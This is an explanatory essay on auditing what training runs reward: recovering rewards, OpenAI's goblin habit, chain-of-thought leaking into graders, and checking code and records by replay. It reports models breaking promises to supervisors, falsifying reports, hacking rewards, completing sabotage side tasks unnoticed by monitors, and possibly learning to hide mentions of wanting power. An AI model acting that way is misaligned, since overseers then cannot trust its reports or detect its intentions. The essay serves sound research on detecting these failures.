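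Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these functions performed similarly well but assigned rewards of different sizes. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The run had used only one reward, so this variety shows that the evidence was not enough to identify it. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength because it could reflect the range of human preferences.

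In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They use models with up to 8 billion parameters. As in the earlier study, the reward is a weighted sum of a text's internal representation, and each pair contains one text the model wrote before fine-tuning and one it wrote after, both for the same prompt. They treat the later text as the choice of a noisy judge of the kind that Skalse and colleagues assume.

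Fitting this model amounts to guessing which model wrote which text in each pair. The best possible guess depends only on the two texts' log-ratios. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the method would therefore recover the log-ratio, with the same problems of early stopping and unknown scale. An auditor who has both models' weights can calculate the log-ratio directly. Fitting a simpler function to it is useful mainly for scoring text that neither model wrote.

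The recovered reward ordered about 75% of pairs correctly for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a second task, with a grader for helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. These figures make it hard to judge how good the recovery was, because even the true reward wouldn't score 100%. In the example with answers A and B, the starting model sometimes writes A when the trained model writes B, so the true reward would order only 80% of pairs correctly, leaving out ties.

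### Precision and correctness

Bou and colleagues' main evidence that they reduced the ambiguity is that the distribution over rewards narrowed. They processed the data in five rounds, starting each round from the result of the previous one. They measured the distribution's width by its *log-determinant*, which falls as uncertainty about the weights decreases. It was −196 after a single round of fitting and −897 with five rounds, while accuracy on pairs stayed about the same (0.760 and 0.752).

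A narrower distribution means the weights are more precise if the assumed model is right, but it doesn't show that the model is right. Suppose a grader rewards only politeness, polite answers tend to be longer, and the auditor's only feature is length. If the later text is one unit longer in 73% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest, the estimated weight on length settles at about 1. Its standard deviation falls from about 0.23 after 100 pairs to about 0.02 after 10,000, so the auditor becomes more certain about the weight on a feature that the grader ignored.

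The calculation also treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor is looking for. Suppose that in every pair of texts, one text scores exactly one unit higher than the other on both politeness and length. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, an exact calculation after 100 such pairs still gives each a standard deviation of about 0.72, while the independent approximation gives 0.22. The log-determinant would therefore fall sharply even though the data couldn't distinguish a reward for politeness from a reward for length.

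The fall from −196 to −897 makes each weight's standard deviation only about 16% smaller if it is spread evenly over the reward's weights. There are about 2,048 of these, because the 1-billion-parameter model represents text with that many numbers. An exact calculation would give the same final distribution whether it processed the same data in one round or five, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation.

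A more practical test was to train new models on the recovered reward. Models trained on the first round's reward produced meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original grader and kept the text fluent. As with the simulated robots, this similarity in results doesn't show that the recovered reward matches the original.

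The distribution was good at flagging unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88 at distinguishing the affected outputs, where 0.5 is chance, while the toxicity classifier alone scored below 0.6. An auditor could use this uncertainty to decide where not to trust the recovered reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behaviour.

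### What was rewarded and what the model learned

Even a perfect account of a model's behaviour may be misleading about its training. As with the mistaken answer key in the maths run, a model that does what its developers intend looks the same as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward, until the developers' intentions and the expected reward conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a test meant to distinguish the two kinds of model. It defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

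The simplest test would be to tell the model in a prompt what the grader wants. This sometimes works. One late training checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. But capable models often suspect that such a prompt is a test, and then do what they think the real evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through further training:

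1. They generate fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. The other party might be users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. There are about 4,600 documents for each party.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how much more often the model chooses a behaviour when the grader is the party that prefers it.

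The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The test includes a second party because a simpler version failed. In that version, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which EU law required a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law and adopted the style. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences prevents the model from treating one party's preference as the other's.

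Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the released model. They first used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose between the early and late checkpoints. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

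They then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. In the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
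|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents. Most of the difference therefore comes from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. A plausible explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

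### How far to trust the test

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Their explanation is reasonable, since training did move the results towards users, but it implies that the test measures changes more reliably than absolute levels.

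They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these results are better evidence that the method measures something general.

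The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training method repeatedly before the test worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expects that false documents may stop working on more capable models, which would be better at noticing that they are false.

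### Reasoning from behaviour back to training

The two late copies of the o3 checkpoint show why this matters for an auditor. Both had been through the same reinforcement learning with the same graders, and neither set of documents contained scores for answers. Yet one copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%. An auditor who applied inverse reinforcement learning to both would probably conclude that training had rewarded breaking promises in the first copy and keeping them in the second.

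An auditor of a reward-seeking model therefore has to consider the model's beliefs about its grader as well as its behaviour. Those beliefs may be useful evidence, because a model that has learned to predict its grader must have learned something about it during training. But Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. The model's written reasoning can also leave these beliefs out. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

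Repeating the test during training might help find a faulty grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the model's tendency to side with the grader over the developers could mean the grader has started rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. They haven't yet tested this, and the signal would miss some faults. For example, a model could learn to skip every difficult test in a programming task without forming any beliefs about a grader. Changing its beliefs about the grader might then have no effect on what it does, even though its training rewarded cheating.

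## Finding what a learned grader rewards: cases from 2026

The grader in the small maths run is a few lines of code, so an auditor can read it and see what earns a reward. Many runs instead use a neural network as the grader, often a language model that reads and scores each answer. The training code still shows how scores become updates, but "maximise the grader's score" could describe almost any objective. Which answers score well depends on the grader's weights, its prompt and the text the program gives it.

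A change to any of these can change what the run rewards while the training code stays the same. Suppose the prompt asks for a mark out of ten for "a playful, knowledgeable style". An auditor who read only the prompt would not know whether the grader's weights lead it to give puns high or low marks. They also would not know whether the program that assembles the grader's input cuts off long answers before the conclusion, or includes text that the developers never meant the grader to see.

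Even a slight preference in the grader can matter, because GRPO standardises the scores. Suppose eight answers to a question are equally good, but two mention a goblin, and the grader gives those two 7.2 and the others 7.0. After standardisation, the goblin answers have advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if the goblin answers were right and the rest were wrong. Real answers differ in other ways too, which dilutes the effect, but a consistent preference of 0.2 points could still shift the model's behaviour over a long run.

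Nobody can yet reliably tell what a learned grader rewards from its weights. But an auditor with access to the grader can run it on any text, and one with stored rollouts can look at what it scored highly during training.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit to a reward. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't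 seem especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

This clustering made a general internet trend an unlikely explanation, because a trend would have spread more evenly. But it didn't show that training had rewarded mentions of goblins. The Nerdy personality's standing instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world might have produced some on their own, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected training mainly because the habit seemed to grow with each release.

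With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI next compared reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks may both invite mentions of creatures and be easy to score well on. Methods like GRPO also base their updates on comparisons between outputs from the same task.

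The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it consistently favoured the outputs with creatures. OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed this reward, but scoring a personality would be hard without a model.

### What the 76.2% figure counts

OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward showed "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets". In those datasets, outputs with creature words tended to score higher than outputs to the same problems without them. The figure is not the percentage of sentence pairs in which the grader preferred the goblin version.

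The share of datasets with positive uplift could be very different from the share of pairs in which the goblin output scored higher. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs, and the goblin output wins three by 0.5 points and loses seven by 0.1. If uplift means the average difference, it is +0.08, so the dataset counts as positive even though the goblin output lost most of the comparisons. The share of datasets also doesn't show how large the uplift was.

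OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If creatures had no effect on the grader's scores and each dataset were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 16 out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the calculation treats the datasets as independent and ignores that OpenAI picked this reward out from others. The more rewards an auditor checks, the more likely it is that one will stand out by chance.

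The comparison also can't show whether the grader rewarded the creatures themselves or something that tends to accompany them. Playful answers probably contain more goblins, and the grader was supposed to reward playfulness. Either possibility would explain the habit, because the updates would have made goblins more common in both cases. But the difference matters for fixing the grader, since one that rewards a whole style could teach the model a new tic once the goblins are gone. The problem was evidently broader than two words. When OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

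### How the habit spread

The program applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

An auditor who had only the models would therefore have misjudged when training rewarded goblins. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy instructions, and from 0.01% to 0.04% without them. The log-ratio from the previous section is log 4, or about 1.39, in both cases. This would imply that training had rewarded goblins about equally in both conditions, when it had rewarded them in only one. OpenAI could tell the difference because it knew when each reward applied and had the scored rollouts.

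The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, but repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would be a stronger test, since it would show whether the goblins still appeared elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason. Mentions had already dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that drop came from withdrawing the instructions, so it isn't evidence about the reward.

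### Private reasoning in the grader's input

Many models write a *chain of thought* before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to look for signs that the model intends to cheat or deceive. If a grader also reads it and marks down answers whose reasoning mentions cheating, the model can earn a higher score by cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of their graders' input, but both disclosed in 2026 that they had sometimes failed.

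In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a technical error let the reward depend on the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes all involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse, and a disproportionate share occurred late in training.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which are trained to predict which answer people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic gives the 8% figure only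 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not say how the error was noticed.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the smaller error should have led Anthropic to rework its development process before training Mythos Preview. Redwood also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, which apparently happened because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid such training. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thanks Anthropic for its openness and acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the chain of thought.

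The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. Redwood cited the fact that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and reports that people at the company were working hard to protect the chain of thought. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also taken the chain of thought as input.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when RL grades a model's chain of thought, and found the accidental cases by running it over past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the faulty grader scored 1.5% of rollouts, and GPT-5.4 Instant.

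Anthropic's problem continued in later models. According to Webull, a brokerage that summarised Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the chain of thought leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic is introducing controls meant to bring this below 0.1%. The report also discloses that a production run trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Webull attributes this to a bug in the training data, which taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught the bug during training, but an audit of the graders alone would have missed it.

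Monitoring what the model does during training is unlikely to reveal a leak of this kind, because a rollout can look the same whether or not the grader saw the reasoning. Anthropic's automated monitor reads rollouts for *reward hacks*, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. In tests on realistic examples, it detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for each to count as a severe issue. Anthropic says the monitor missed a hack in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it. A monitor that doesn't know the right answer could easily make the same mistake.

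### How many grader inputs to read

A more direct check is to read exactly what the program sent to the grader. Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random inputs would probably have been enough to catch the 8% error, if the reader knew that the chain of thought wasn't supposed to be there.

If a fraction f of inputs has the fault, the chance that n random inputs include at least one faulty input is

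1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%. With f = 0.0001, it is about 1%. For a 95% chance, an auditor needs about 3/f inputs when f is small, which comes from solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for n.

| Share of inputs with the fault | Case with about this share | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
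| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 93.5% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Anthropic's new target | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | The smaller Opus 4.6 error | 1.0% | About 30,000 |

By the same formula, an auditor who finds no fault in 100 random inputs can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than about 3% of inputs. A clean sample of that size wouldn't have ruled out the error in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

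Random sampling is inefficient when faults are concentrated, as they were at Anthropic. If faulty environments always show the grader the chain of thought, checking one input from each environment will find them all, however rarely the run uses them. The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected only one type of request. If it affected a tenth of the inputs of that type, an auditor who sampled that type separately would need 29 inputs for a 95% chance of finding it, instead of about 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood also suggests checking more closely the parts of training that have the most influence, such as the end.

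When the auditor knows what to look for, a program can practically check every grader input. For example, it can check whether each input contains the chain of thought from its rollout. Someone reading 100 inputs could still notice problems that nobody thought to search for, such as truncated answers or a reference solution for the wrong question.

Redwood Research guesses that one person would have needed a few hours to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. Developers may also lack a representative sample of environments before a model's first full run, so they might only be able to find some faults afterwards.

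### Changing one thing and rescoring

Reading a grader's inputs shows what information it received, but not whether that information affected the score. If a program checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, including the chain of thought in its input doesn't change the score. A preference model given the same input might produce a lower score because the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

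Redwood proposes a test that can tell these cases apart:

1. Take a random sample of stored rollouts.
2. Change the chain of thought in each one and leave everything else alone.
3. Score both versions with the same grader.
4. Check whether the scores differ by more than they would if the auditor scored the same version twice.

The same test would work for goblins. An auditor could replace each goblin with an equally playful comparison that has no creature in it. If the score fell, the grader was responding to the creature. If it stayed the same, the grader was probably responding to the playfulness. The two are harder to separate by comparing existing rollouts, where goblins and playfulness tend to occur together.

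The system card for Opus 4.6 includes a test of this type, in which Anthropic checked whether Claude models grade more leniently when they believe another Claude model did the work. The graders scored records of an AI agent's actions from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour, and the prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model. A model that wasn't among the graders had produced all the records, so only the label differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores when the label was Claude, especially when reminded that they were Claude themselves. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

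If the grader in a GRPO run gave every answer the same bonus for being Claude's work, the bonus would cancel, but a bonus only for answers that mention goblins would still affect training.

### The noise floor

A learned grader may give the same text a different score each time, which limits how small an effect the test can detect. Suppose repeated scores for one input have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the average difference over 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.14. An auditor would struggle to distinguish a true effect of less than about 0.3 points from zero.

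Running the grader without randomness doesn't fully solve this, because even an irrelevant change to the input may move the score slightly. The auditor therefore needs a control, such as replacing the chain of thought with different but equally innocent reasoning.

Measuring smaller effects requires far more pairs. Redwood Research imagines a grader that mostly ignores the chain of thought but lets it shift the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If the shifts all go the same way, the average effect is 0.01 points. With the same noise as before, an auditor would need about 80,000 pairs for this effect to be twice the standard error. The training run may include many more rollouts than that, so a bias too small for the auditor to measure might still influence the model.

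Rare effects are easier to find if the auditor chooses the edit. Suppose a grader penalises only reasoning that mentions a wish for power, and the model writes such reasoning once in a thousand rollouts. A random sample will contain very few examples, but the auditor can insert such a sentence into every rollout in the sample. A large penalty would then show up within a few dozen pairs of original and edited rollouts. This works only for effects the auditor thinks to test, and it doesn't show how often the model would have written the sentence itself.

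### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic doesn't know how much the 8% error affected Mythos Preview. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's chain of thought with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse on maths problems. This suggests that the original wording didn't carry hidden information, but not that the chain of thought included everything relevant.

Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

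Training on the chain of thought could have contributed to both changes, but these comparisons can't show whether it did. Opus 4.6 had the same error as Mythos Preview, so it isn't an unaffected baseline. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differ in many other ways. Anthropic also points out that both models learned from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, which could have had a similar effect.

OpenAI had better evidence. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI rescored rollouts with two graders, one that was given the chain of thought and one that wasn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that weren't given it but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and this score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For comparison, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not that of GPT-5.4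 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that the exposure probably did little damage. Redwood had sharply criticised Anthropic's processes, but here it judges that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the exposure would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are mainly about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. For instance, if two graders with different prompts disagree 3% of the time, comparing them can't rule out that seeing the chain of thought changes 1% of scores.

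Redwood describes a scenario that would fit all of the published evidence. In 0.1% of the affected rollouts, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power, and the grader gives a lower score only in those cases. Over the run, the model learns to stop mentioning this goal, while the rest of its reasoning and the monitoring score stay the same. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of wanting power or something similarly concerning.

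The affected rollouts would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's review gives this figure as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The larger figure would be right if the grader's scores changed in 1% of cases. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the correct share would be 150 million tokens.

The mistake weakens Redwood's argument that OpenAI's run may be so large that even 1.5 parts in 10,000 of it exceeds the training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages a chain of thought. The correct fraction is 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood also assumes that weak pressure over many rollouts has the same effect as strong pressure over proportionally fewer. This holds for simple policy-gradient updates with small steps, but may not hold for a real run.

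OpenAI tested whether scale mattered by deliberately training models with graders that could see the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and they didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, but notes that rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear at a different rate, and would like to see the experiments repeated for such admissions.

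Redwood Research also suggests a more informative way to report the comparison between graders. OpenAI could average the scores over several prompts, take the average difference between graders that see the chain of thought and graders that don't, and divide it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. The result would indicate how much of the reward came from the chain of thought, whereas a rate of agreement doesn't distinguish small differences in score from large ones.

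How convincing this evidence is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information before publication, but kept the scale of its reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood says the evidence wouldn't persuade someone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

### Rewards from earlier runs

A model can also pick up a habit that a grader rewarded in a different model's training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a tic more common in a model's outputs, and developers then use some of those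 outputs as training examples. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress the mentions of goblins.

Reasoning habits can spread in the same way. Anthropic starts its models' training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Claude models also write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Redwood Research's preferred explanation is that Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see, and doesn't distinguish strongly between the answer and its private reasoning. Training on the answers would then shape the private reasoning as well. Redwood suspects that the accidental exposures aren't the main reason for the difference.

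An auditor could therefore examine every grader in a run and find nothing wrong, even though the model has a habit that a grader rewarded in an earlier run. To trace the habit, the auditor would need to know which models wrote the fine-tuning data and what their graders rewarded.

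## How far reviewers and records can be relied on

An auditor who derives an effective objective from training code assumes that they have read the code correctly and that the developers used it to train the model. Researchers have measured how often language models miss things when they read code. An auditor has to rerun part of the training to check that the code and records belong to the model.

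### How often readers notice a discrepancy

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected cases in which a paper describes one method and its code implements another. They searched 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 repositories, and 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce other researchers' results. After several rounds of filtering by language models and by hand, they kept 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. They also had GPT-5 alter the code of another 204 papers, which added 543 synthetic discrepancies.

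A mismatch between the paper and the code counts if it meaningfully changes the method. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, leave out a described step, or include an important step that is missing from the paper. About a quarter of the real cases concern the loss, so finding these mismatches is close to an auditor's task of comparing a declared objective with the code.

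Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper and its code and asked them to list the discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had an advantage because it had written them. The models had the most trouble with steps that the paper leaves out, since a reader of the paper has no cue to look for them. They also did worse on longer inputs.

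False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked reports that matched no known discrepancy and found that 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 85.7% of GPT-5's were correct. The mistakes often came from ambiguous passages in the paper or wrong assumptions about what a library function does.

These figures may overstate how well the models perform. Somebody had already noticed every real case in the dataset, so the subtlest discrepancies are probably missing. Most models also did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. The code an auditor examines is usually private, so a model would not have seen it in training.

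Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, improved detection by searching in both directions. Some agents list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code, while others list notable steps in the code and look for each one in the paper. The results on the 92 real discrepancies were:

| Method | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 58.7% | 52.2% |
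| One model, told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Several agents, no safeguards | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 75.0% |

Without safeguards, the GPT-5.4 agents raised many more false alarms, and the share of correct reports fell from 91.5% to 74.2%. Some agents assumed details that the paper never stated, and others reported trivial code. In Dude, agents settle disagreements by checking the paper's wording, and they discard code that has little to do with the paper's contribution. This raised the share of correct reports to 93.7%.

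Dude with GPT-5.4 missed 18 of the 92 discrepancies. If a reader has an 80% chance of finding each discrepancy, and a project has six, the chance of finding all of them is about 26%. Six is a reasonable number, since Baumgärtner and Gurevych ended up with 129 verified discrepancies in 20 papers, although those papers were already known to contain some. Newer models than those in either study would probably find more.

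### Discrepancies that don't count

The SciCoQA definition excludes a mismatch in default hyperparameters if the user could set the paper's value in a configuration file or on the command line. That makes sense for checking whether the code can carry out the published method, but an auditor needs to know which values a particular run used, because some hyperparameters, such as group size and β in GRPO, change the objective.

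The definition also excludes ordinary bugs, such as the flipped sign in Ziegler and colleagues' run, and small constants added for numerical stability, such as GRPO's ε. A reader with a perfect score on this test could therefore still get the objective wrong. An auditor should ask for the full list of settings in memory when the run started, including any defaults the library filled in.

### Different implementations of the same algorithm

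A reviewer can learn even less from an algorithm's name than from a paper. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters throughout and training five agents per game with each implementation. Three implementations beat a professional human player's score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%.

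Even the three better implementations had significantly different scores in nine of the 56 games. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences, but Hundal and colleagues found a cause for some of the nine. One implementation used an older game library that let episodes run beyond 108,000 frames, while the other two used a newer library that stopped them there. When Hundal and colleagues imposed the same limit on all three, the first implementation's average score on Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 0.85 million, close to the others' 0.88 and 0.95 million. The differences disappeared in three of the nine games, and the other six remain unexplained.

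The episode limit was a default in the game library, so an auditor who read only the PPO code would have missed it. The limit affects the objective because the agent can't earn reward after it. It also affects the measured score, since a longer episode gives the agent more time to collect points.

Hundal and colleagues then repeated three experiments from a widely cited study of another algorithm, DDPG, using a different implementation. Two of the three conclusions changed. For example, in the original study, leaving rewards unscaled worked best, but in the repeat it was no better than the alternatives.

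These experiments used game-playing agents, and the DeepSpeed bug showed that different scores don't prove different objectives. But the statement "we trained with PPO" isn't enough to work out what a run optimised.

An auditor can also use a second implementation as a check. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) compares two independent implementations of a medical fine-tuning run in four stages:

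1. Before training, both must compute the same loss from the same weights and data.
2. After loading the released model, they must have the same parameters.
3. They must turn each training record into the same sequence of tokens.
4. During training, their losses on held-out data must agree at 42 points.

A disagreement between the implementations at one stage may explain disagreements at later stages. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two different models can have the same average loss, and both programmers might have misread the specification in the same way.

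### Checking records by replay

Even if an auditor understands the code perfectly, the developers may have handed over the wrong version, changed it halfway through the run, or deliberately supplied records from a different run. The usual way to check is to replay part of the training:

1. During the run, the developer saves complete checkpoints and the order of the data, and publishes a *hash* of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the files changes.
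2. The auditor picks some segments of the run at random.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment and reruns the training steps with the recorded data and random seeds.
4. The auditor compares the resulting weights with those the developer recorded at the end of the segment.

In *SciCheck* (2026), the random choice of segments depends on a number that doesn't exist until the developer has published the hash, so the developer can't know in advance which ones to get right. After each choice, the developer can delete the other segments, which saves a lot of storage.

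The comparison usually allows small errors, measured relative to how far the weights moved. If the weights moved a distance of 2 during a segment and the replay ends 0.02 from the recorded weights, the error is 1%. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) uses a similar measure and notes that replay takes so much computation that an auditor can check only a small subset of segments.

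As with grader inputs, a small random sample can easily miss an isolated fault. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, an auditor who replays 20 of them has a 2% chance of catching it. An isolated change can still matter. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

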